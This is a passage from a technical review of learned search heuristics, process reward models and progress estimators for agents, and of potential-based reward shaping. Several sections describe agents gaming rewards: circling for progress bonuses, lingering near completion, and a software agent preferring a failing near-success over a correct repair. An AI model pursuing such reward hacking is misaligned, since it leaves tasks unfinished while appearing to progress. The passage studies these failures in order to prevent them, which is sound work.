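Low scores like these slow A* down, but only overestimates can make it miss the shortest route. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) designed a loss function to prevent overestimates. They used simplified Rubik's Cubes, such as one that ignores everything except the eight corner pieces. These puzzles are small enough to list every exact distance to the solution in a table. The table never overestimates the distance for the full cube, because solving the whole cube also solves the corners. They trained networks to reproduce such tables in a fraction of the memory.

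The network gives a probability p(k) to each possible distance k. The usual loss rewards only the probability on the true distance d, so it treats an answer that is too high the same as one that is too low. The admissibility loss is

−log( sum over k ≤ d of (k/d)^β · p(k) ) − η · log p(d)

The first part gives credit for any answer k up to the true distance d and none for answers above it. The credit shrinks as k falls, because otherwise a network could do well by always answering low. A higher β makes it shrink faster. The second part, with a small weight η, pulls the answer towards d.

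| Simplified cube | Overestimated, usual loss | Overestimated, admissibility loss | Average estimate, admissibility loss | Average true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 0.2% | 0.00003% | 8.76 | 8.76 |
| 6 edges | 9% | 0.009% | 6.92 | 7.65 |
| 7 edges | 1.4% | 0.002% | 7.45 | 8.51 |

The paper describes the corner network as fully admissible, but its reported rate of overestimation amounts to about 26 states out of 88 million. The classical way to shrink a table is to store only the lowest value in each group of entries. This method never overestimates, but with about the same memory its average estimate for the corners was only 6.84.

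Rare overestimates need not make A*'s solution much worse. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if A* can reopen states, the cost of the route it finds exceeds the optimal cost by at most the largest overestimate on an optimal route. The proof follows the one for admissible heuristics, except that f on the optimal route can now exceed the optimal cost by the size of the overestimate.

They also bound how well this carries over to new problems. For a puzzle with n states and N training problems, the expected extra cost is, with high probability, at most

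average over the training problems of the largest overestimate + a term that shrinks roughly as √(n/N)

Sakaue and Oki (2022) gave the first bounds of this type in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*. Their bounds add up all the inconsistencies along the route, while the newer one uses only the largest overestimate. In this general form, the guarantee is of little use for the full Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10^19 states, because N would have to be about that large. Other versions depend on the number of states in the simplified puzzle, or mainly on the size of the network. All of them assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

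### Lowering every estimate by the same amount

Most tasks have no table of exact distances. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tries to do without one. Sahay trains the network by value iteration, but lowers each target by 0.1 and penalises overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates. After training, Sahay calibrates the network by scrambling the puzzle 10,000 times, finding the largest amount by which an estimate exceeds the number of scrambling moves, and subtracting that amount from all estimates.

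| Puzzle | Network | Start states not overestimated | Solved | Average expansions | Re-openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 Lights Out | ordinary | 100% | 100% | 205.7 | 0 |
| | calibrated | 100% | 100% | 329.3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle | ordinary | 66% | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |
| | calibrated | 100% | 100% | 13.8 | 0 |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube | ordinary | 76% | 74% | 141.7 | 0 |
| | calibrated | 100% | 58% | 212.3 | 0 |

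On Lights Out and the cube, the network had exactly the same results before and after calibration, so the offset was probably zero. In a separate test on the 8-puzzle, lowering the targets made 91.8% of estimates admissible, the lopsided penalty raised this to 98.0%, and the offset removed the remaining overestimates. The ordinary network also overestimated on the 8-puzzle, but all its solutions were still as short as possible. Any detour in that puzzle adds at least two moves, so by Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem, overestimates below 2 cannot lengthen a solution.

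The calibration step can also miss overestimates, because it uses the number of scrambling moves in place of the true distance. Ten random moves can partly cancel out and leave a puzzle only six moves from solved. If the network estimates 9, it overestimates by 3, but the calculation compares 9 with 10 and does not count this as an overestimate. The offset can therefore be too small, although Sahay calls the use of scrambling moves conservative. The 100% for the 2 × 2 cube has the same weakness, because that test also used the number of scrambling moves.

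An offset also cannot repair disagreements between neighbours. If two states one move apart score 8 and 3, an offset of 2 turns the scores into 6 and 1, and the estimate still falls by 5 in one move. Sahay acknowledges this but takes the absence of re-openings as a sign that the heuristic is consistent in practice. This is weak evidence, because A* reopens a state only if it first reached it by a longer route, and these puzzles are small. Checking each move for violations would have settled the question.

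A learned heuristic can violate few consistency conditions and still lead A* to poor routes. In *Learning Heuristics for A\**, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2022) trained a heuristic on random networks of 16 points, with a penalty for inconsistency. On denser networks of 256 points, it satisfied 99.5% of the consistency conditions, but A*'s routes cost 73.5% more than the best ones on average.

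Some designs guarantee certain properties whatever the network learns. *AAC* (2026) combines lower bounds that each follow from the triangle inequality, so the result is always admissible and consistent, but it needs an explicit map of the states and the costs between them. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) turns each state into a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists with a function that always obeys the triangle inequality. The estimates are consistent only if the learned distance across each step is also no greater than that step's cost.

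### What "empirically admissible" covers

A heuristic is empirically admissible if a test on sampled states found no overestimates. If 10,000 independent samples contain none, we can be 95% confident that the heuristic overestimates fewer than about 0.03% of states drawn the same way. This bound doesn't apply to states drawn differently. Sahay's test covered only the states where searches began, and those were scrambled by at most ten moves, whereas the hardest 8-puzzles take 31 moves to solve.

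Sahay also checked all 512 states of the small Lights Out puzzle. The calibrated network overestimated none of them. The ordinary network overestimated 13.48%, although it had overestimated none of the sampled states. Ten thousand scrambles should have reached most of the 512 states, so the two figures may come from different training runs. Even so, the absence of overestimates in a sample evidently did not show that this kind of network never overestimates.

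If an agent earns reward for lowering the estimated distance, training can steer it towards states where the estimate is wrong, even if those states are rare among random scrambles. A measured error rate of 0.03% therefore does not limit how often the agent reaches such states. The errors that training favours are underestimates, which admissibility permits, as the two swapped tiles showed, and an offset that lowers every estimate cannot remove them.

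### Training on the order of states

Greedy search uses only the order of the scores, so a network could learn that order directly. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, learned the order with a standard ranking method on planning-competition problems and solved more of them than with heuristics fitted to distances.

Fitting distances along solved examples has a particular weakness. A network can learn the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 along a solution perfectly and still give 0.5 to a wrong turn that it never saw in training, and greedy search will then take the wrong turn. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a heuristic that has zero training error. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, therefore compare each state s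 on the solution with the alternatives t that the search could have expanded at that point. Each pair contributes

log( 1 + exp( f(s) − f(t) ) )

to the loss, where f is g + h for A* and h alone for greedy search. The term is close to zero when s scores well below t. Dead ends become easier to handle too. Their true distance is infinite, which a network cannot be fitted to, but a ranking only requires them to score worse than the right move.

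A* solved more problems with the ranking loss than with fitted distances on all 16 test sets, which covered eight kinds of problem. The share solved rose from 36% to 91% on a set of elevator-scheduling problems, and from 42% to 55% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with seven boxes. Greedy search, with the ranking loss designed for it, tied on four of the easier sets and improved on the other 12. When the loss ranked only states along the solution, A* solved 75% of the elevator problems, so part of the gain comes from including states off the solution path in training.

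*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) uses a similar loss to train a model to rank moves that an automatic checker accepts above moves it rejects in the same state. Accepted moves may not be equally useful, so the paper also uses the number of remaining steps as a weak signal.

A ranking score does not estimate the number of steps remaining, so a fall from 8 to 3 in one step no longer proves an error. Chrestien and colleagues note that their heuristics are not guaranteed to be admissible or goal-aware, so no particular score marks a finished task. Training compares states only within the same problem, so a score of 5 on two different tasks need not mean similar progress. An alarm therefore can't use one fixed threshold across tasks unless someone calibrates the scores separately.

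## How progress is learned for language-model agents and robots

A program learning to solve the Rubik's Cube can scramble a solved cube, try all 12 moves and score the results. This doesn't work for software repair or web tasks, because nobody can list every state of a code base or every text an agent might type, and random changes to a finished repair rarely produce a realistic half-finished one. Progress labels for these tasks therefore come mostly from recorded runs.

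The record of a run seldom shows the value of a single step. For agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI), *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) explains that the value of a click depends on how the screen changes, what the task requires and what the agent does next. Developers have five main ways to estimate this value, and each introduces its own kind of error into the estimator. They can rerun the task from a given step, use the step's position in a successful run, contrast successful runs with failed ones, compare runs in pairs, or ask a general vision-language model.

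### Repeated rollouts from one step

To label a step, a program restores the state after it, lets a policy finish the task N times and counts the M runs that succeed. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives two versions of the label:

soft label = M / N

hard label = 1 if M is at least 1, otherwise 0

The estimator takes in the task and the run up to that step, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between r and the label y:

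−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

With soft labels, the loss is lowest when r equals the policy's chance of success, so the estimator learns that policy's value function. Hard labels are higher on average, because a state is labeled positive if even one rollout from it succeeds. With eight rollouts, a state from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time is labeled positive with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

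Producing the labels also takes a lot of computation. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) count 80 rollouts for a ten-step answer to a mathematics problem, at eight per step. At the same rate, labelling one 100-step agent run would take about 40,000 further steps if every rollout continued to step 100. Even with eight rollouts per step, the soft label is typically off by about 0.18 when the true chance of success is 0.5.

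### The policy behind the score

More rollouts reduce the label's sampling error, but the label still depends on the policy that generated them. Suppose a repair needs only one more line of code, in a programming language that the policy handles badly. The policy finishes the repair in one of eight rollouts, which gives a label of 0.125, while a better policy finishes it in seven of eight. Both labels are accurate for their own policies, but an overseer who read 0.125 as a measure of how close the repair is to completion would abandon it when it was nearly finished.

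A capable policy can cause the opposite error. If it recovers from a mistaken step, that step gets a high label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from eight rollouts with human judgments of the same steps in mathematics. Across seven rollout models, the labels agreed with the humans only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did not solve the problem, since a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

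Their remedy is to have a language model read each successful rollout and discount it if a later step explicitly corrected the step being tested. With a small model as the judge, agreement rose to 67–69%. It is less clear that such rollouts should be discounted in agent work. If an agent can easily undo a wrong click, the high label correctly estimates its chance of success, but it misleads an overseer who wants to know whether the agent has done something wrong.

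Ding and colleagues instead adjust for the policy's general ability. If c is its success rate from the step and c₀ is its success rate from the start of the problem, the corrected label is

min( c / c₀, 1 )

If a weak model succeeds 25% of the time both before and after a step, the step gets a label of 1. It gets the same label with a strong model that succeeds 80% of the time both before and after. This makes labels from different models more comparable as judgments of correctness, but they still don't measure progress, because every step that leaves the chance of success no lower than at the start gets a 1. This method also cannot correct for a weakness that affects only the rest of the task, such as the unfamiliar programming language.

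Developers can also choose the policy that generates the rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends measuring how much a step changes the chance of success under a "prover" policy separate from the one being trained. A prover that recovers from every mistake, or fails from every state, has the same chance of success before and after each step, so its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

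### When a state cannot be restored

All these labels require returning to the same state many times, which is often possible for code in an isolated test environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train software agents without a learned estimator. It selects up to four decisions in each run, favouring edits and steps where the policy was uncertain. For each decision, it restores the saved state, has the policy take a different action and lets it finish the run. The decision's credit is the outcome of the actual run minus the outcome of the alternative, so it is −1, 0 or 1.

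A single comparison of this kind is noisy. If the policy would succeed 40% of the time after either action, the two runs still end differently 48% of the time. Over many runs, the method still helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the trained agent solved 41.7% of tasks, against 36.4% with outcome rewards alone. Training used 321 hours of GPU time instead of 188, but outcome-only training with the same total running time reached only 36.7%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a learned step scorer that follows a written rubric, reached 39.1% with 233 hours in Li and colleagues' reproduction. Conditions were favourable, since the team trained only on tasks that behaved consistently when rerun.

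Web tasks are harder to rewind. *WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes safe actions, which change something temporary, from destructive ones, which change stored data and may be impossible to undo. Earlier web agents returned to a state by resetting the site and replaying every action, which works on a test copy but not on a live site. On a live site, eight rollouts that each complete a purchase would place eight orders. Rollout labels are therefore often missing for the actions where a mistake does the most harm. A simulated copy of the site can supply these labels, but they then describe success in the simulation rather than on the live site.

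### AgentPRM: promise and progress

As an alternative, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a process reward model for language-model agents on complete runs, without restoring any state. They call it *AgentPRM* (Sanjiban Choudhury's February 2025 method of the same name is separate). They argue that an agent's step is seldom simply right or wrong. For example, a web agent can undo a bad click with the back button, and it may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there.

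Their model estimates two quantities. Promise is the expected final reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q(s, a) = expected final reward

Progress is the difference that the action makes, where V(s) is the expected reward before it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In these tasks, each action has a predictable effect and the reward comes only at the end, so the value of the current state, V(s), equals the promise of the previous step. Progress is therefore the change in promise from one step to the next.

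The model gives each step one score, M, and training compares it with a label, Q̂:

loss = ½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² + β [ (M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1}) ]²

with β set to 1. The first part penalises wrong promise and the second wrong progress. Suppose two consecutive labels are 0.4 and 0.6. Scores of 0.5 and 0.7 are each off by 0.1, and so are scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so the promise part treats them alike. But the second pair has lost the improvement between the steps, and only the progress part penalises this. The extra term therefore favours estimates with the right differences between neighbouring steps, which is what an agent choosing its next action needs.

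To make the labels, the team samples 16 complete runs per task. The last step's label is the reward the run earned. Earlier labels combine the model's current scores along the run, a method called temporal-difference learning with generalised advantage estimation:

δ_t = r_t + γ M_t − M_{t−1}

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward, which is 0 until the end, γ is a discount for delay, and λ, set to 0.95, gives less weight to later changes. Take γ = 1 and suppose the score is 0.4 before an action, 0.5 after it, 0.7 after the next action and flat from then on. The label for the first action is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training raises that action's score from 0.5 towards 0.69 because the score rose again after the next action.

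Xi and colleagues tested the model on WebShop (a simulated online store), BabyAI (a grid world with keys and doors) and TextCraft (crafting items from recipes). No task ran longer than 20 rounds. An agent with 3 billion parameters used beam search, which tries several actions from each state and keeps the highest-scoring branches. The figures below are for the widest search, which kept eight branches and tried eight actions from each.

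| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search with a model that scores outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model that gives each step its run's reward | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and BabyAI's is an average reward. With about 100 test tasks in each environment, the WebShop lead is large, but the BabyAI lead of 0.7 over the next-best scorer is too small to mean much. Removing the progress term lowered performance. When choosing the best of several complete runs, AgentPRM achieved average results similar to the other scorers' with less than an eighth of the computing.

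For a smaller agent on WebShop, widening the search from two branches to eight raised the success rate from 30.5% to 62.5% with AgentPRM but lowered it from 19.5% to 8.0% with the outcome model. Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives may explain the drop.

On WebShop, the new labels needed about half as many sampled tokens (pieces of text) as labels from 16 rollouts per step, and on BabyAI about a third as many. They also gave better search results on both. The new labels still depend on the policy that generates the 16 runs. They also include the model's own current scores, so an early error can spread to neighbouring steps, as it can in value iteration on puzzles. Labelling does not require restoring earlier states, but the beam search does, which is possible in a simulated store but may not be in a real one.

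### Position in a successful run

A much cheaper label needs one successful demonstration and no rollouts. If the demonstration has T steps or video frames, the target at step t is

t / T

The estimator takes the task and either the current frame or the run so far, and returns progress as a fraction. Training can use squared error, or sort progress into bins and use cross-entropy.

This label assumes that every step contributes equally. If a robot pauses for a tenth of its demonstration, the target rises by 0.1 while nothing happens, so the estimator learns elapsed time. Failed runs get no usable label because they don't end with the task finished. Wang, Niu and colleagues use human labels of mistakes, which let the target fall, but no faster than it had been rising. A quick accident that undoes a lot of work therefore lowers the target only slightly.

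*ProgRM* (2025) measures progress by key steps instead of elapsed time for agents that use phone apps. It collects successful runs of the same task, groups similar ones and takes the longest sequence of actions that each group has in common as the key steps. A step that matches the third of four key steps is labeled 0.75, and any other step keeps the label of the last key step before it. Wasted steps therefore add no progress, and a failed run can still get partial credit. A second version takes its key steps from intermediate rewards built into the test app.

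In the paper, agents with 7 billion parameters were trained on tasks in the WikiHow app and tested on 150 others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of the time, solved 56.0% of the test tasks.

| Reward model | Agent's success rate | Failed runs judged successful, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 58.7% | 22.0% |
| Progress, labels from recipes | 59.3% | 7.3% |
| Progress, labels from the app's own rewards | 62.0% | 1.3% |

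The recipe version beat outcome rewards by one task out of 150, and the other version beat them by five. The reduction in false positives is much clearer, but it is largest where the app already supplied the milestones, which most real software does not do. Recipes also miss details. The recipe-trained model sometimes gave a high score when the agent gave an article a thumbs-down instead of the thumbs-up it was told to give. A recipe can only contain what past successes had in common, so it may include a harmless habit or give too little credit to a valid new route.

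For software agents, Cui and colleagues count both the tests repaired and the files relevant to the repair that the agent has seen. They keep the highest value reached so far, so reopening the same file earns nothing. The file measure requires a known solution that identifies the relevant files.

### Contrasting successful runs with failed ones

Outcome labels alone can still provide information about individual steps if there are enough runs. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier on pairs of a state and an action. The target is 1 if the pair comes from a successful run and 0 if it comes from a failed one, and the loss is again cross-entropy. If f is the classifier's output, with both groups given equal weight, then f/(1 − f) estimates how much more common the pair is in successful runs than in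 failed ones. The agent's reward is

reward = outcome reward + λ · clip( log [ f / (1 − f) ] )

where λ is a weight and clipping limits extreme values. An action that occurs in 10% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones gets log(0.25), or about −1.4.

Every wasted step in a successful run gets a target of 1, as it does under the outcome-based labels that AgentPRM outperformed. Contrasting successful runs with failed ones corrects for this only if the same wasted steps also appear in failed runs. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the odds of success after the action divided by the overall odds of success. If half the runs containing an action succeed and 20% of all runs do, those odds are 1 and 0.25, so the ratio is 4. The classifier therefore learns a kind of value function too, averaged over the policies that collected the runs, and it can give a good state a low score if those policies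 usually failed from there.

Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have predictable effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises success. Intuitively, a state and action that once led to success can do so again. The proof covers exact visit counts, but the experiments use a neural network, and the effects of a real robot's actions are not fully predictable.

In experiments, the method improved robot policies that already worked some of the time. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, final success rates exceeded 80%, and agents learned faster than with the other rewards tested. With a large pretrained robot model that started at 10% to 30% success on four tasks, training needed about half as many steps to reach 90%. On a real robot arm, success exceeded 80% on three tasks, two of which the robot failed to learn from outcome rewards alone. Failed runs were useful as negative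 examples, since learning slowed when the team replaced some of them with successful runs. If a policy never succeeds, the classifier has no positive examples unless someone provides demonstrations, and in that case the method did about as well as an older one that only imitates demonstrations.

### Comparing runs in pairs

It is easy to say that a successful attempt was better than a failed one, even though it may be hard to say whether the failed one got 30% or 50% of the way. The usual loss, which Zheng and colleagues describe, has the same form as the ranking loss for search heuristics and is close to zero when the better run scores well above the worse one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model sees two robot videos at once and predicts which one does the task better. The model is trained at the same time on t/T labels from successful videos,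 so that its scores keep a scale from 0 to 1.

Some video pairs contrast a success with a failure at the same task, and others contrast the right task with a different one. In the rest, the worse video is a successful one with part of it played backwards, so that progress appears to be undone. Each video is cut to eight frames so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

The team tested the model on 976 videos from scenes outside the training data. They measured how well its scores rose with time in successful videos and how well its final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking measure runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

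| Training | Rise with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| t/T labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| with comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| with comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The model trained only on t/T reproduced elapsed time almost perfectly but was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. A progress estimator tested only on successful runs can therefore look reliable even if it cannot recognise failure.

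Comparing two runs shows which was better but not where the worse one went wrong. Wang, Niu and colleagues note that reversed video is an imperfect substitute for real mistakes because it can show physically impossible events, such as a dropped object flying back into the hand.

### Asking a general model

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can estimate progress without any task-specific training. Given a description of the task and a series of video frames, it outputs a completion percentage for each frame. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model was shown the frames in order, it returned steadily rising percentages whatever happened in the video, so the scores for successful and failed runs looked largely the same. *ROVER* (2025) describes these percentages as hallucinated progress.

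Shuffling the frames prevents the model from simply giving each frame a higher score than the last, so it has to judge each one by its content. The model still sees the true first frame, marked as 0%, because many videos would look equally plausible in reverse. All frames go into one request, which helps the model keep its scores consistent. On one set of robot videos, the correlation between the scores and the true order was 0.74 with this method and −0.08 when the model judged frames one at a time.

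The correlation was much lower on harder tasks. On 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median correlation was 0.12, or 0.37 when the model first saw one solved example. Detecting success from the scores was 71% accurate across six simulated tasks. When the overhead camera did not show a drawer or a set of gears in enough detail, giving more weight to high-scoring steps in training made the robot worse at both tasks.

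The problem persisted when Liang and colleagues ran the shuffling method with a newer model, GPT-5 mini. It scored only 0.19 for ranking attempts on a test where their own model scored 0.64. *ARS* (2026) instead has an agent build a timeline of events and check each one against the video before drawing a progress curve. This makes it easier to trace a high score to a particular event, but the evidence is still limited to what the camera recorded.

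### One run under each kind of label

Suppose an agent has to change the address in a phone app. It opens the wrong page, gets stuck there, goes back and then succeeds. The table gives invented but consistent labels for this run. The last column compares how many successful and failed runs contain the same step, on a logarithmic scale capped at 3.

| Step | t/T | Recipe | Successful rollouts | Log ratio (successful : failed runs) |
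|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens Settings | 0.125 | 0.25 | 5 of 8 | +0.2 (100% : 80%) |
| 2. Opens Notifications | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 of 8 | −1.4 (10% : 40%) |
| 3. Scrolls down | 0.375 | 0.25 | 2 of 8 | −1.6 (8% : 40%) |
| 4. Scrolls again | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 of 8 | −2.1 (5% : 40%) |
| 5. Goes back to Settings | 0.625 | 0.25 | 5 of 8 | +0.7 (10% : 5%) |
| 6. Opens Account | 0.75 | 0.5 | 7 of 8 | +0.9 (100% : 40%) |
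| 7. Types the address | 0.875 | 0.75 | 8 of 8 | +1.6 (100% : 20%) |
| 8. Saves it | 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 | +3 (100% : 0%) |

The screen is the same after steps 1 and 5, but t/T scores the two steps 0.125 and 0.625. The recipe does not account for the detour, so an alarm based on it would detect only that the score had stopped rising. Soft rollout labels show both the trouble and the recovery. Hard labels would be 1 at every step, because at least one rollout from each step succeeds.

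A pairwise comparison would rank this run above a failed one but would not identify steps 2 to 4 as the weak part. If the other run had also succeeded, but without the detour, a comparison based on outcomes would not favor either run. A vision-language model shown the screens in order would probably give each step a score close to t/T, the step number divided by the total number of steps. If the screens were shuffled, the model would have no visible basis for scoring steps 1 and 5 differently, because their screens look identical. But if the app shows no confirmation after saving, steps 7 and 8 also look identical, even though only step 8 completes the task.

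These differences matter more when the labels are used as rewards. If the reward at each step is the change in score, the agent receives a total of 0.5 for the useless loop from step 2 to step 5 under t/T. Under the rollout labels it receives a total of zero, because the three losses and the final gain cancel out. The classifier's log ratio is already a reward for each step, and it totals −4.4 over the loop before weighting.

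## Adding progress rewards without changing the goal

A developer can add a progress estimator's scores to the outcome reward so that the agent gets feedback at every step. The agent then learns to maximise the sum, and the policy that does this may not be the one that finishes the task most often. Whether the two policies are the same depends more on how the trainer turns the scores into rewards than on how accurate the scores are.

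### Rewards an agent can collect without finishing

The simplest scheme rewards the agent with its progress score at every step. If finishing gives a reward of 1, an agent that waits for 50 steps in a state scored 0.9 collects 45, so it gets more reward by staying almost finished than by finishing, even if the 0.9 is exactly right.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, where a language model wrote reward functions for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals. One function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, and it completed the task about 5% of the time.

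The table gives average success rates over ten training runs. For the "revised" column, the language model saw the results of short trial runs and a list of common faults, and could rewrite its function up to three times.

| Task | Outcome reward only | Generated once | Generated and revised | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
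| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

None of the generated rewards was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but some still helped a great deal. On LavaGap and FourRooms, however, every kind of added reward in the table did worse than adding no reward.

The team also used an alarm that flagged a reward function when the average reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. This catches cases like the circling agent, but it can also trigger on an agent that is still learning. In reruns with three seeds, switching the alarm off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led to unnecessary rewrites.

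Rewarding the agent only when the score rises stops it from collecting reward by waiting, but it can still do so by moving back and forth between states. Moving from a state scored 0.4 to one scored 0.6 earns 0.2. If moving back has no penalty, the agent can repeat the move, and after making it ten times it has collected 2, twice the reward for finishing.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name, describes an agent that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a football robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball.

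Giving the bonus for each milestone only once would stop the circling. But Wang, Tang and colleagues point out that it can still change which runs the agent prefers. If each of four milestones adds 0.3, a failed run that passes all four gets 1.2, while a successful run that passes none gets only 1.

### Paying for the change in score

The remedy is to charge for losses at the same rate as the trainer pays for gains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form, known as potential-based reward shaping. The trainer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which here is the progress score. For a move from s to s', it adds

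F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is again the discount for delay, at most 1 and applied once per step. With γ = 1, F is simply the change in score, so the trip from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2 and the trip back costs 0.2.

Over a whole run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, nearly everything cancels. The discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

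Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the trainer also sets the final state's potential to 0, the progress rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between.

The same sum works from any state s in the middle of a run. If Q(s,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in s and then following some policy, the expected reward with shaping is

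Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same amount is subtracted under every policy. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best without shaping also falls 0.05 short with it.

This proof does not require Φ to be accurate. The ranking of policies would be the same even if the estimator scored states at random. A good Φ only makes learning faster. The ideal Φ is the value function of the best policy, since the best action in each state then earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less.

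The γ in the formula matters when the discount is below 1. Suppose the learner uses γ = 0.99 but the trainer rewards the plain change in score. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2, while moving back one step later subtracts only 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Each round trip then gains 0.002, so the learner can again collect reward by going back and forth.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. If the designer knows nothing more about the task, any change to the reward that does not have the potential form may make a worse policy optimal, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

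### The score of the last state

The final potential is easy to get wrong. In the following invented run, a software agent starts from a bug report, at a progress score of 0.1, and ends with a repair that looks nearly right but fails the hidden tests. The outcome reward is 0, and γ is 1.

| Action | Score before | Score after | Reward if the final score is set to 0 | Reward if the final score is kept |
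|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the function in the bug report | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Rewrites part of it | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Makes the reported example work | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Submits, and the hidden tests fail | 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.1 | +0.8 |

If the final score is 0, the agent loses at the end everything it gained along the way. Its total is −0.1, the same as for an agent that submits the code unchanged. If the trainer instead keeps the final score, the false near-success earns 0.8.

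That can be enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose a more thorough approach produces a correct repair 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the score at 0.1. If the final score is kept, a correct repair earns 1 for the outcome plus 0.9 for the rise from 0.1 to 1. The thorough approach is then worth 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76 on average, less than the 0.8 from reliably producing the false near-success. If the final score is set to 0, the thorough approach is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average, and the false near-success is worth −0.1.

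The potential at the end of a run doesn't have to be zero. In one of Klassen's examples, the goal has a potential of 9. This does no harm because every run ends at the goal and, without discounting, only differences between potentials matter. Problems arise when runs can have several endings with different potentials.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) draws on work by Grześ to apply the same rule to runs that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Without this rule, an agent could reach a state scored 0.9, wait for the time limit and keep the reward.

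Setting the final potential to 0 also subtracts the last progress score from the final reward in successful runs. In the example, a correct submission from a state scored 0.9 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at the last step. If a state could score above 1, a correct submission from it would earn a negative reward. The best policy would still be to finish, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid finishing.

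### Trainers that compare whole runs

Many trainers of language-model agents only compare the totals of a group of runs from the same start. In GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, the credit for run i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every step of the run gets that credit. Potential-based shaping has no effect here. With γ = 1 and a final score of 0, it adds −Φ(s₀) to every total, and since all the runs share a start, this is the same number each time. Four runs with outcomes 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The mean drops by 0.1 as well, so the credits are exactly what they were before.

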